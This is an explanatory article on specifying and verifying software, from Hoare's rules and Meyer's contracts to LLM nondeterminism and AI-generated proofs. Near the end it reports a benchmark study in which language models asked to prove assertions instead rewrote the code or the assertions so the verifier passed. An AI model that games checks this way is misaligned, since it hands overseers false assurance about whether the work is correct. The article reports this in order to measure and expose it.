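# Specifying and checking correct behaviour of software components, from Hoare logic to run-time contracts, and the limits of these methods for probabilistic models

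## Components, specifications and stochastic models

A software component is a part of a software system that other parts use through a defined interface. The textbook chapter *What are Software Components?* gives Szyperski's stricter definition as the most widely adopted one. Szyperski also requires that outsiders be able to deploy the component on its own and combine it with others. This requirement explains much of the interest in specifications, since people who build on someone else's component seldom read its code and have to rely on a statement of what it does.

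A specification states which behaviours of a component count as correct, precisely enough that each behaviour either satisfies it or does not. A program can be correct only with respect to a specification. For example, a program that returns zero for every input correctly implements "return a number no larger than ten" but fails most other specifications. People who call a program correct without naming a specification usually have an unwritten one in mind.

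Suppose a shop wants a component that reads a customer's email and the order record and returns a refund amount. The shop has two firm rules: the refund must never exceed the order total, and no refund may precede an approval. In ordinary code the component and the few lines that use it might look like this:

```
def refund_amount(email, order):
    claimed = first_amount_in(email)     # 0 if the email names no sum
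    return min(claimed, order.total)

def settle(email, order):
    amount = refund_amount(email, order)
    if approved(order, amount):
        pay(order, amount)
```

The function `first_amount_in` looks for the first sum of money in the email, which is crude. From "I paid $60 and would like $20 back" it extracts a claim for $60. The other version hands the email to a language model:

```
def refund_amount(email, order):
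    reply = model(instructions, email, order)
    return number_in(reply)
```

This version will very probably find the $20. It can also handle customers who name no sum or who write in Portuguese, which is why a shop would want it. However, it no longer includes the `min`. A programmer can and should put it back around the model's reply, so that the refund stays within the order total whatever the model returns. No similar one-line fix can ensure that $20 was the right sum.

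### Every run, or this run

For either version, one can ask whether every possible run meets the specification or only whether the current run does. A proof covers every run. The proof that the ordinary code respects the limit on the amount is short. `refund_amount` returns the smaller of two numbers, one of which is the order total, so it never returns more than the total for any email. Errors in `first_amount_in` don't affect this result. Hoare's 1969 proof rules make this kind of reasoning systematic by working through a program statement by statement. A run-time check covers only the current run. Just before paying, the program compares the amount with the total and stops if the amount is larger. A contract divides written obligations between a caller and a component, and one can either prove its conditions or check them at run time.

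A trace is the ordered record of events that one run produces. Let R be the set of all traces the program can produce and Φ the set of traces the specification permits. A proof must establish that R ⊆ Φ, while a run-time check determines whether the trace w of a single run is in Φ. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) make this distinction in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* and note that the check works on a black box, because testing whether w ∈ Φ doesn't require knowing R. The definition uses traces because a rule like the shop's approval rule can be broken only by the order of events, here `approved` and `pay`, and not by any single return value.

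What one gives up is coverage, as *Introduction to Runtime Verification* acknowledges. A clean record for Monday's refunds is no guarantee for Tuesday's.

### How a language model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities for the next token:

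pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case that happens to suit a refund desk. Their vocabulary has only four entries, each standing for an action, and the network gives them the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities come out as follows:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
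|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then samples a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, a number from there to 0.839 selects the escalation, and so on. The software appends the selected token to the text, the network scores the whole vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The language model is therefore a stochastic model, a component that returns a draw from a probability distribution that depends on its input.

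At temperature 1, the toy refund desk turns away about one customer in fifty purely because of the random draw. Halving the temperature cuts that to roughly one in a thousand, but no positive temperature brings it to zero, because an exponential is never zero. If the operator samples from the full distribution, every string of tokens has some probability, so R contains every string. The model alone therefore cannot guarantee any rule that some string would break. Two common settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. This shrinks R a great deal, but the tokens are discarded according to their probability, regardless of whether they lead to a refund larger than the order.

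So far the model only returns a number. With a tool call, which is a structured request, it can make other software act. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, one run produces a request to look up order A173 and another produces a request to escalate the case as a refund dispute. The requests differ by only a few tokens, but they are different events for the customer. An agent is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls in a loop. The surrounding software executes each call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, so one unlucky early token can change everything that follows. An agent at the refund desk might have both an approval tool and a payment tool. The order of approval and payment would then depend on what the model generates, whereas the ordinary code controls it with an `if` statement that anybody can read.

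### Temperature zero on a shared server

Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the token with the highest score. Most software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding (the formula itself would divide by zero). On a shared server, the same email still often produces different refunds, even though no token is drawn at random.

The primary account is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, published in September 2025. They gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

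The same prompt can produce different texts because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size changes with traffic, and the low-level routines split up their long sums differently for different batch sizes. The token scores for the same prompt therefore differ very slightly between busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these discrepancies spread from layer to layer and from token to token. They are usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, a discrepancy in the last digit can reverse their order, and the texts differ from that point on.

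An older explanation for the varying results was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects it for this case because identical batches give bit-for-bit identical results. Results appear random to a customer because they depend on which other customers' requests are in the batch.

He and his colleagues then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for 1,000 requests after some tuning, compared with 26 seconds for the standard ones.

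Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which also lists the type and number of processors and the numerical precision as factors that change greedy outputs. In November, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still said that practitioners wrongly assume greedy decoding is reproducible. Some vendors no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the parameters that the model ignores, and in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users report an error message when they try to set it.

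### Randomness, size and the missing specification

It is hard to prove much about a language model because its output is random, its possible inputs and outputs are too many to enumerate, and nobody has written down what a correct output is. People often give randomness as the reason, but it is probably the mildest of the three difficulties. Each can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies.

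Randomness alone does not make a proof impossible. If a die roll replaces `claimed` in the ordinary code, the refunds become absurd, but `min` still keeps each one within the order total. Randomness can also be removed. Hydari and Iqbal argue that if two copies of a model have the same weights, text, decoding procedure and numerical environment, and their random-number generators start from the same seed, they compute the same probabilities and draw the same token. Both append that token, so the same conditions hold at the next step, and by induction the whole outputs agree. A shop that controls its own server to this degree has turned its refund component into an ordinary function from emails and orders to amounts, so it can replay a bad case and look for the cause. But an email that gets the wrong refund will now get the same wrong refund every time, and fixing the seed does not show which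 emails those are.

The shop could not test every possible complaint. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered exhaustive testing for a far simpler component, a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs and took some tens of microseconds for each, so a complete test would have lasted more than 10,000 years. The multiplier was not random and everybody knew what a correct product was, so the number of inputs alone ruled the test out. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of 20 tokens, and most complaints to a shop are longer than that.

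Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism, because sampling a black box can reveal errors but never rule them out. The `min` in the refund code is useful structure because that one line keeps the refund from exceeding the order total, whatever the email says. A network with a fixed seed also has structure, which anyone with the weights can inspect. But that structure consists of billions of learned numbers, and no programmer wrote a line there to enforce the refund limit.

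Even if the shop had unlimited time to run the seeded model on every possible email and order and store the results in a table, somebody would still have to mark each entry right or wrong. For example, a customer who bought two mugs might write that one arrived chipped and the other is not really the colour in the photograph. The shop's two rules allow any refund from nothing to the full price, as long as someone approves it first, and neither fixing the seed nor using a faster computer narrows that range.

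Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish between a description of what a task should accomplish and a description of how to verify an answer, either of which may be missing here. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the equation, while "Refund what is fair" supplies neither. One failure they cite is Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, which misinformed a customer about whether a ticket qualified for a refund; the airline eventually had to honour the mistaken policy. They suggest specifying the policies and verifying answers against them. Making the output deterministic would not have guaranteed a correct answer, since greedy decoding on a perfectly reproducible server could have given the same wrong answer to everyone who typed the same question.

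The ordinary code has no specification for the mugs either. If the email names no sum, the function returns zero, which is unfair to someone with a chipped mug. But a programmer had to choose a rule before the ordinary code could run, whereas the version with the model runs before anyone has chosen one. A colleague can read the programmer's rule, "pay the first sum mentioned, up to the total", in the code and object to it.

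## Proving that a program meets its specification

In 1949 Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition, which is much easier if somebody has written down the column totals. He wanted programmers to attach assertions to points in a program, so that a checker could verify each step between assertions separately. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) describes how Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967 and made it precise for flowcharts.

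Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* replaced the flowcharts with rules for ordinary program text. Most tools that prove properties of code still use some version of these rules.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare writes P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. If Q needs no precondition, the word "true" takes the place of P. (This R is a condition on variables, unrelated to the set of traces R above. Later authors usually move the braces and write {P} Q {R}.)

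| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Assignment | P₀ {x := f} P, where P₀ is P with f written in place of every x |
| Consequence | From P {Q} R and R ⇒ S, infer P {Q} S. From P {Q} R and S ⇒ P, infer S {Q} R |
| Composition | From P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, infer P {Q₁; Q₂} R |
| Iteration | From P ∧ B {S} P, infer P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P |

The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition to the precondition. For 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 to hold after x := x + 1, the same condition must hold beforehand with x + 1 in place of x, so the precondition is 1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10. Floyd reasoned forwards, which also works but is clumsier, because the new assertion has to refer to the value of x that the assignment overwrote.

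The consequence rule lets one replace a proved postcondition with a weaker one, or a precondition with a stronger one. The composition rule lets one combine proofs about two consecutive pieces of code when the first one's postcondition is the second one's precondition.

The iteration rule needs an assertion P, called the loop invariant, that each pass of the loop body preserves if the loop condition B is true when the pass begins. If P holds before the loop, it then holds after any number of passes, including none. When the loop stops, B must also be false, since otherwise there would be another pass. The rule does not show how to find the invariant, and finding it is usually the hard part of a proof.

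### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example divides x by y and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r. All variables are whole numbers from zero upwards.

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

For x = 7 and y = 2 the values develop like this:

| | r | q | r + y×q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| After the first pass | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 2 | 7 |
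| After the third pass | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The loop stops because 2 ≤ 1 is false, and 7 divided by 2 is indeed 3 with remainder 1. The last column never changes, so x = r + y×q is a good candidate for the invariant. It fails in the middle of each pass. For example, when r has dropped to 5 and q is still 0, the sum is 5 instead of 7. This is allowed because an invariant only has to hold again at the end of the pass.

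The example so far shows only one run of the program. Hoare's proof covers all values of x and y in twelve lines. The letter I below stands for the invariant x = r + y×q.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true ⇒ x = x + y×0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | x = x + y×0 {r := x} x = r + y×0 | assignment |
| 3 | x = r + y×0 {q := 0} I | assignment |
| 4 | true {r := x} x = r + y×0 | consequence, 1 and 2 |
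| 5 | true {r := x; q := 0} I | composition, 4 and 3 |
| 6 | I ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y×(1 + q) | arithmetic |
| 7 | x = (r − y) + y×(1 + q) {r := r − y} x = r + y×(1 + q) | assignment |
| 8 | x = r + y×(1 + q) {q := 1 + q} I | assignment |
| 9 | x = (r − y) + y×(1 + q) {r := r − y; q := 1 + q} I | composition, 7 and 8 |
| 10 | I ∧ y ≤ r {r := r − y; q := 1 + q} I | consequence, 6 and 9 |
| 11 | I {the loop} ¬(y ≤ r) ∧ I | iteration, 10 |
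| 12 | true {the whole program} ¬(y ≤ r) ∧ I | composition, 5 and 11 |

The last line states that when the program finishes, the remainder r is smaller than y and x = r + y×q. Only lines 1 and 6 need arithmetic. Given the invariant, a computer can derive the other ten by matching patterns.

A computer can represent integers only up to some maximum. When a result exceeds it, a machine may stop, return the maximum or wrap around to zero. Hoare chose nine arithmetic axioms that hold for non-negative integers in all three cases. The proof uses no other arithmetic axioms, so it is valid on any of these machines.

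Even so, he called the theorem a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. The program "x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0" provably meets the same specification without doing any division, because the specification doesn't forbid changing x and y.

### Programs that never finish

The precondition in line 12 is "true", so the theorem also covers division by zero. With x = 7 and y = 0, the loop condition 0 ≤ 7 is true. Each pass subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q, so r stays at 7 and, on ideal integers, the loop never stops. The triple still holds because it only describes what is true if the program terminates. By the same reasoning, a program that always loops forever satisfies every postcondition.

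A triple in Hoare's sense therefore expresses partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, the result is right. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. Adding the precondition y > 0 guarantees this for the division program, because each pass then lowers r by at least 1 and r can't fall below zero, so the loop makes at most x passes. Turing had already asked for a decreasing quantity of this kind in 1949. For his example, a factorial routine, he offered 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k.

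Hoare preferred to prove conditional correctness, meaning that a program gives the right result if it finishes, and to rely on the computer to warn if it had to abandon a run. This is acceptable for software at a refund desk, where somebody will notice if the program hangs, but it would be a poor choice for software that controls brakes.

### From annotated code to a formula

To prove a triple by hand one has to guess the assertions between the statements. In 1975 Dijkstra turned most of this guessing into calculation. He defined the weakest precondition wp(Q, R) as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which Q is certain to finish with R true. A program Q with precondition P and postcondition R is then totally correct just when P implies wp(Q, R). Code without loops needs only three equations:

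- wp(x := f, R) = R with f in place of every x
- wp(Q₁; Q₂, R) = wp(Q₁, wp(Q₂, R))
- wp(if B then Q₁ else Q₂, R) = (B ⇒ wp(Q₁, R)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(Q₂, R))

For the division program and Hoare's postcondition, the weakest precondition is y > 0. If one drops the requirement that the program finish, it becomes "true", which is what Hoare used. (A later version for programs that make random choices computes probabilities and averages where Dijkstra's computes a condition.)

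Loops are the exception, because a loop's weakest precondition seldom has a usable formula. The programmer therefore writes an invariant, and the tool checks that it holds on entry, that the loop body preserves it, and that the invariant and the exit condition together imply the condition required after the loop.

Leino's *Extended Static Checking* describes two tools from the 1990s that apply this approach, one for Modula-3 and one for Java. The programmer annotates the code. The tool adds its own checks, such as that a reference isn't null before the program uses it, and computes one large logical formula, the verification condition. An automatic theorem prover then searches for values that make the formula false. If it finds any, the tool issues a warning that points to a line of the program. If no such values exist, the program is free of the errors in question. Verification conditions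 tend to contain a great many cases, each mathematically shallow, so they suit a machine much better than a person.

Newer tools use the same approach. Dafny, a programming language with built-in proofs, translates programs into an intermediate language called Boogie, whose verifier produces formulas for the solver Z3. Frama-C does something similar for C programs.

Leino's tools were deliberately unsound. They ignored arithmetic overflow because checking for it would have given users too many warnings. If a program adds two non-negative numbers and creates an array of that size, the tools assume that the size is non-negative. In Java, a large enough sum wraps around and becomes negative, so the tools would miss the error. Tools that aim at full proofs can't ignore overflow, and they require far more annotation.

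### A proof for the refund code

To prove the limit on refunds, the shop's programmer might write the following, in notation close to Dafny's. The code uses an `if` in place of `min`.

```
refund_amount(email, order) returns amount
    requires 0 ≤ order.total
    ensures  0 ≤ amount ≤ order.total
{
    claimed := first_amount_in(email)
    if claimed ≤ order.total
        then amount := claimed
        else amount := order.total
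}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition and the line with `ensures` the postcondition. (Eiffel popularised such clauses in the 1980s, mainly as run-time checks.) The tool works backwards through the `if` and arrives at this formula, with t for the order total and c for the claimed sum:

0 ≤ t ⇒ (c ≤ t ⇒ 0 ≤ c ≤ t) ∧ (c > t ⇒ 0 ≤ t ≤ t)

The solver finds a counterexample to the formula for `refund_amount`. With t = 60 and c = −20, the first branch returns −20, so the shop would charge a customer who had complained. The result can't exceed the upper limit, but nothing yet guarantees that `first_amount_in` returns a non-negative amount. The programmer therefore adds "ensures 0 ≤ result" to that function, and the tool separately checks that the function's body satisfies this condition. The formula for `refund_amount` now has no counterexample, and neither the solver nor the programmer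 has had to look at any emails.

The tool checks each call using only the called function's specification. A programmer can therefore rewrite `first_amount_in` without invalidating the proof of `refund_amount`, as long as the new version meets the same specification.

The approval rule needs one more annotation, which makes `pay` require `approved(order, amount)`. The only call to `pay` is inside an `if` with the same condition, so the resulting formula amounts to "approved implies approved". The proof is trivial, but it assumes that approval doesn't change between the test and the payment. If a manager can withdraw approval during that time, the real system may break the rule even though the proof is correct.

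### Why no tool settles every case

No tool can take any program and any specification and always correctly determine whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Henry Rice's theorem, published in 1953. If a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text looks, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

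The refund limit shows why. Take any program p at all, and put it into this function:

```
def refund_amount(email, order):
    run(p)
    return order.total + 1
```

If p halts, the function returns too much and breaks the limit. If p runs forever, the function never returns, so it respects the limit for the same reason that the division program is partially correct when y = 0. A tool that could determine whether any program respects the refund limit could therefore also determine whether p halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every p.

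This result rules out a single procedure for all programs, but we can still prove the version with `min`, whose correctness doesn't depend on a hard question about halting. Most working code is like that, because its author had some reason to believe it was right, and a proof spells out that reason. In the remaining cases, tools require invariants or stop without an answer. By default, Leino's Java checker stopped after five minutes on a formula. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle enumeration could decide everything about it, but there are too many states to enumerate, just as there are too many cases to test Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively.

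### Proved software in use

The best-known program proved to meet its specification is probably seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps applications apart). A team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed the proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract description of what each system call does, a more detailed description that a computer can execute, and about 8,700 lines of C. Using Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof its users write, they showed that each lower layer does only what the layer above permits, which meant proving R ⊆ Φ twice. The work took around 20 person-years, including building the tools.

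The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the machine code, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

One can also prove a compiler correct. CompCert, which Leroy began, translates C into machine code, and a proof in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) shows that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. A group at the University of Utah tested this in 2011 with Csmith, a tool that generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every mainstream compiler the group tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, the group had found no wrong-code error in its proved parts.

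Earlier in the project, Csmith had also found errors in CompCert, though outside the part covered by the proof. Some were in the front end, which nobody had proved correct at the time. In another case, the compiler emitted an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor had left out the size limit, on the assumption that a later tool would catch the problem.

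In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) systematically looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The group read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and found 16 bugs.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
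|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not promise that a duplicated request would take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal at the wrong moment could lead IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |

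Verdi also allowed a client to inject commands. If a client asked for a key whose name contained a line break followed by text formatted as a second request, the server carried out both requests and then answered other requests with the wrong values. The proof assumed that the connecting code passes on requests faithfully.

In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, although they looked specifically for them. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. Most of the 16 bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and a testing kit aimed at that boundary caught 13 of the 16. The sample is small and all three systems were prototypes, but Csmith's results with CompCert fit the same pattern. In both cases the proofs held, and the errors were in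 the specifications, the assumptions, or code that no proof covered.

### Proofs that AI systems write

Most software projects cannot spend 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, noted considerable disagreement over whether proofs would ever be practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the fact that people had to write the proofs by hand.

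That has changed quickly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the language models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Language models suit this work despite being unreliable, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a model submits fifty wrong proofs, a sound checker rejects them all, and only time and money are lost.

The largest software example so far dates from October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude produced the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source code on generated inputs to find crashes. Each test calls the library at a particular entry point. Claude turned the tests into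 theorems that cover all inputs below a certain size, rather than only those that had been tried.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The theorems concern code compiled for RISC-V processors and a mathematical model of Linux. Strictly speaking, they do not cover code compiled for an ordinary laptop's processor, because that is a different program.

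OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq checks every step. Trying to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

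"It never crashes" is a weak specification, because an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would meet it. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code meets a stronger specification, the published standard RFC 1950. This was possible because people had defined the format in writing long ago.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that the proof of seL4 breaks down into 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals. At $12.60 each, the average reported for one proof agent on benchmark problems, proving them all today would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in fees. The paper treats this sum as prohibitive and looks for ways to lower it, but it isn't an unreasonable price compared with 20 person-years of specialists' time. The estimate assumes that the goals in a kernel are no harder than the benchmark's, and it leaves out the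 work of deciding what the kernel should do and stating it formally.

Formal proof has advanced at least as fast in mathematics. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Lean's main community library has 2.5 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted, all because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

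All of this makes it more important that the proof checker is correct. AI agents are also good at finding flaws in software, and in August 2026 Lean's developers had to publish two reports on errors in its kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now comes with a second kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. De Moura points out that this proof assumes the consistency of the set theory behind it, and that the compiler and runtime have not been proved correct. To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, his colleagues translated the new kernel into Rust, so that users can check a proof with both versions, which are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

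### Specifications that AI systems write

A proof checker cannot detect that the theorem it checks is the wrong one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that coding agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language. Some defects got past the prover. In one case the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. Such errors were found only through weaker methods, including test data, trials against other people's implementations and human reading of the specifications.

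A specification can also describe the wrong object. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a run in which Claude rewrote part of Anthropic's own software as a formal model, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but a proof about such a model applies to the actual code only if the two behave alike, and Claude had written the model itself. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in concluding that specification is now the bottleneck, though the SPARK project's experience supports that conclusion.

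In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well six language models write specifications for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. In one exercise, a program has to sort every third element of a list and leave the rest alone. A good specification requires that the output be a rearrangement of the input, that the other elements stay in place and that every third element be in order. Without the rearrangement requirement, a program that overwrites every third element with zero would pass.

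The group therefore tested each specification on concrete cases. A model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts correct pairs of input and output, about 756 per exercise. It also tried to prove that the specification accepts any of ten incorrect pairs, which would show that the specification was too loose. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced acceptable specifications for 28% of the exercises, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, for about 1%.

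These figures probably understate the models' ability. Gemini also wrote the proofs, and it succeeded for only 50 of the 164 specifications written by human experts, compared with 46 of its own. Failures in proving may therefore account for most of the shortfall at the top of the table. Many other specifications failed because they weren't valid Rocq. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, before the proofs for the 123 libraries. The study gives little evidence of how well a current model would do, but it shows how hard it is to grade a specification when a failed proof may be due to the prover.

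Language models asked to help prove a program correct sometimes change the code or the assertion instead. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models C programs that each contained an assertion, and asked for the annotations that Frama-C would need to prove it. In one program the assertion required every element of an array to be zero. A model rewrote it so that some elements could be one, and Frama-C accepted the result. When the researchers excluded every answer that had altered the code or the assertions, success rates fell by about 20% on average. For DeepSeek-R1 on the newer programs, with 32 attempts at each, the rate fell from 65% to 47.5%.

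The most common genuine error in their study was a wrong loop invariant, which is comparatively harmless because the proof fails and the model can use the error message to try again. One model solved 26% of the newer programs with five independent attempts and 57.5% with five rounds of feedback. No similar check catches a bad postcondition. If a model annotates the refund code with "ensures amount ≤ 10 × order.total", the tool will prove that as well.

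## Contracts between callers and components

The precondition and postcondition in the refund proof were formulas for a solver, but they also divide work between two programmers. Whoever calls `refund_amount` has to supply an order with a non-negative total, and whoever writes the function has to make it return an amount within that total. Bertrand Meyer designed the programming language Eiffel around this division of labour and named the method design by contract.

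Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) introduces contracts with the example of a courier in Paris, where each side's obligation is the other's benefit. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but can turn away parcels that are too heavy or not paid for.

His main software example is a routine (Eiffel's word for a function or procedure) that adds a child to a node of a tree:

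```
put_child (new: NODE) is
    require
        new /= Void
    do
        ...
    ensure
        new.parent = Current
        child_count = old child_count + 1
    end
```

Here `new /= Void` means the argument refers to an actual node. `Current` is the node that receives the child, and `old child_count` is the number of children that node had when the call began.

| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
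| Caller | Pass a reference to an existing node | The current node has one more child, and the new node has it as its parent |
| Routine | Insert the node | No need to handle a missing node |

Meyer adds a rule he calls No Hidden Clauses. A caller that satisfies the written precondition is entitled to the postcondition, and the component may not impose further requirements. If `refund_amount` returned nonsense for orders older than 90 days, its author would have to put the age limit in the `require` clause or remove it from the code. Eiffel's online tutorial, *ET*, concludes that a precondition may not depend on a variable the caller can't see, because the caller would have no way to comply.

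A class in Eiffel describes a kind of object, with its data and routines. A class invariant is a condition that every object of the class must satisfy after it is created and after each call to a routine available to outsiders, though it may be false while such a routine is running. The refund desk needs an invariant because two $40 refunds on a $60 order each satisfy `amount ≤ order.total` but together exceed what the customer paid. The invariant `order.refunded ≤ order.total` rules this out, since every routine that changes an order has to preserve it.

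Eiffel's conditions are true-or-false expressions that may call functions, so a programmer can require, for example, that a graph contain no cycles. In the interview *Design by Contract*, Venners (2003) asked Meyer what such expressions leave out. One example in the interview was a routine that turns a pixel red. A postcondition can restrict the pixel's colour values to a range, but it can't state that a person at the screen will accept the colour as red. In much the same way, a postcondition can state that a refund is within the total, but not that it is fair.

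### When to leave out a check

Many textbooks of the time recommended defensive programming, in which every routine checks its inputs even if the caller has already done so. Meyer objects that each extra check adds code, which can contain its own errors and lead to still more checks. In his method, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the routine, never in both. The caller doesn't need to test a precondition that the previous call's postcondition already implies.

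A routine often lacks the information to handle a bad input. When a program requests the top element of an empty stack, a general-purpose stack routine can't determine the right response, but the program may well be able to. Meyer found an Ada textbook whose square-root routine responded to a negative number by printing a message and returning to its caller as if no error had occurred.

The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose `pay` silently lowers any amount above the order total to the total. If a bug in `refund_amount` then adds a zero to every claim, many customers get their whole payment back and no error appears. If `pay` instead has a precondition and the checks are on, the first excessive refund stops the program and points to the faulty call. But Eiffel's checks are a compiler option, and teams often turn them off or reduce them in the finished product so that it runs faster.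 With neither the checks nor the correction, the shop pays $200 on a $60 order. Meyer's argument is therefore good only where a proof or thorough testing has established that callers comply.

It also has a limited scope. *ET* states that contracts govern relations between software modules, and that a program should test what a user types or a device sends with an ordinary `if`. For this purpose, a language model's reply resembles user input, even though it looks like a routine's return value, because no programmer can guarantee that it will satisfy a postcondition. Only the shop's `min` around the reply enforces the limit, so Meyer's objection to redundant checks doesn't apply to it.

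Concurrent programs are another exception, as Meyer points out. One process may test that a queue has room, but another may fill the queue before the first adds its item. The manager who withdraws approval between the test and the payment causes the same problem. The test then has to move into `pay`, which must check the approval and send the money in one step that nothing can interrupt.

### Assigning blame

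A violated precondition means a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition means a bug in the component. Neither would happen in a correct program, so neither is a special case for the program to handle.

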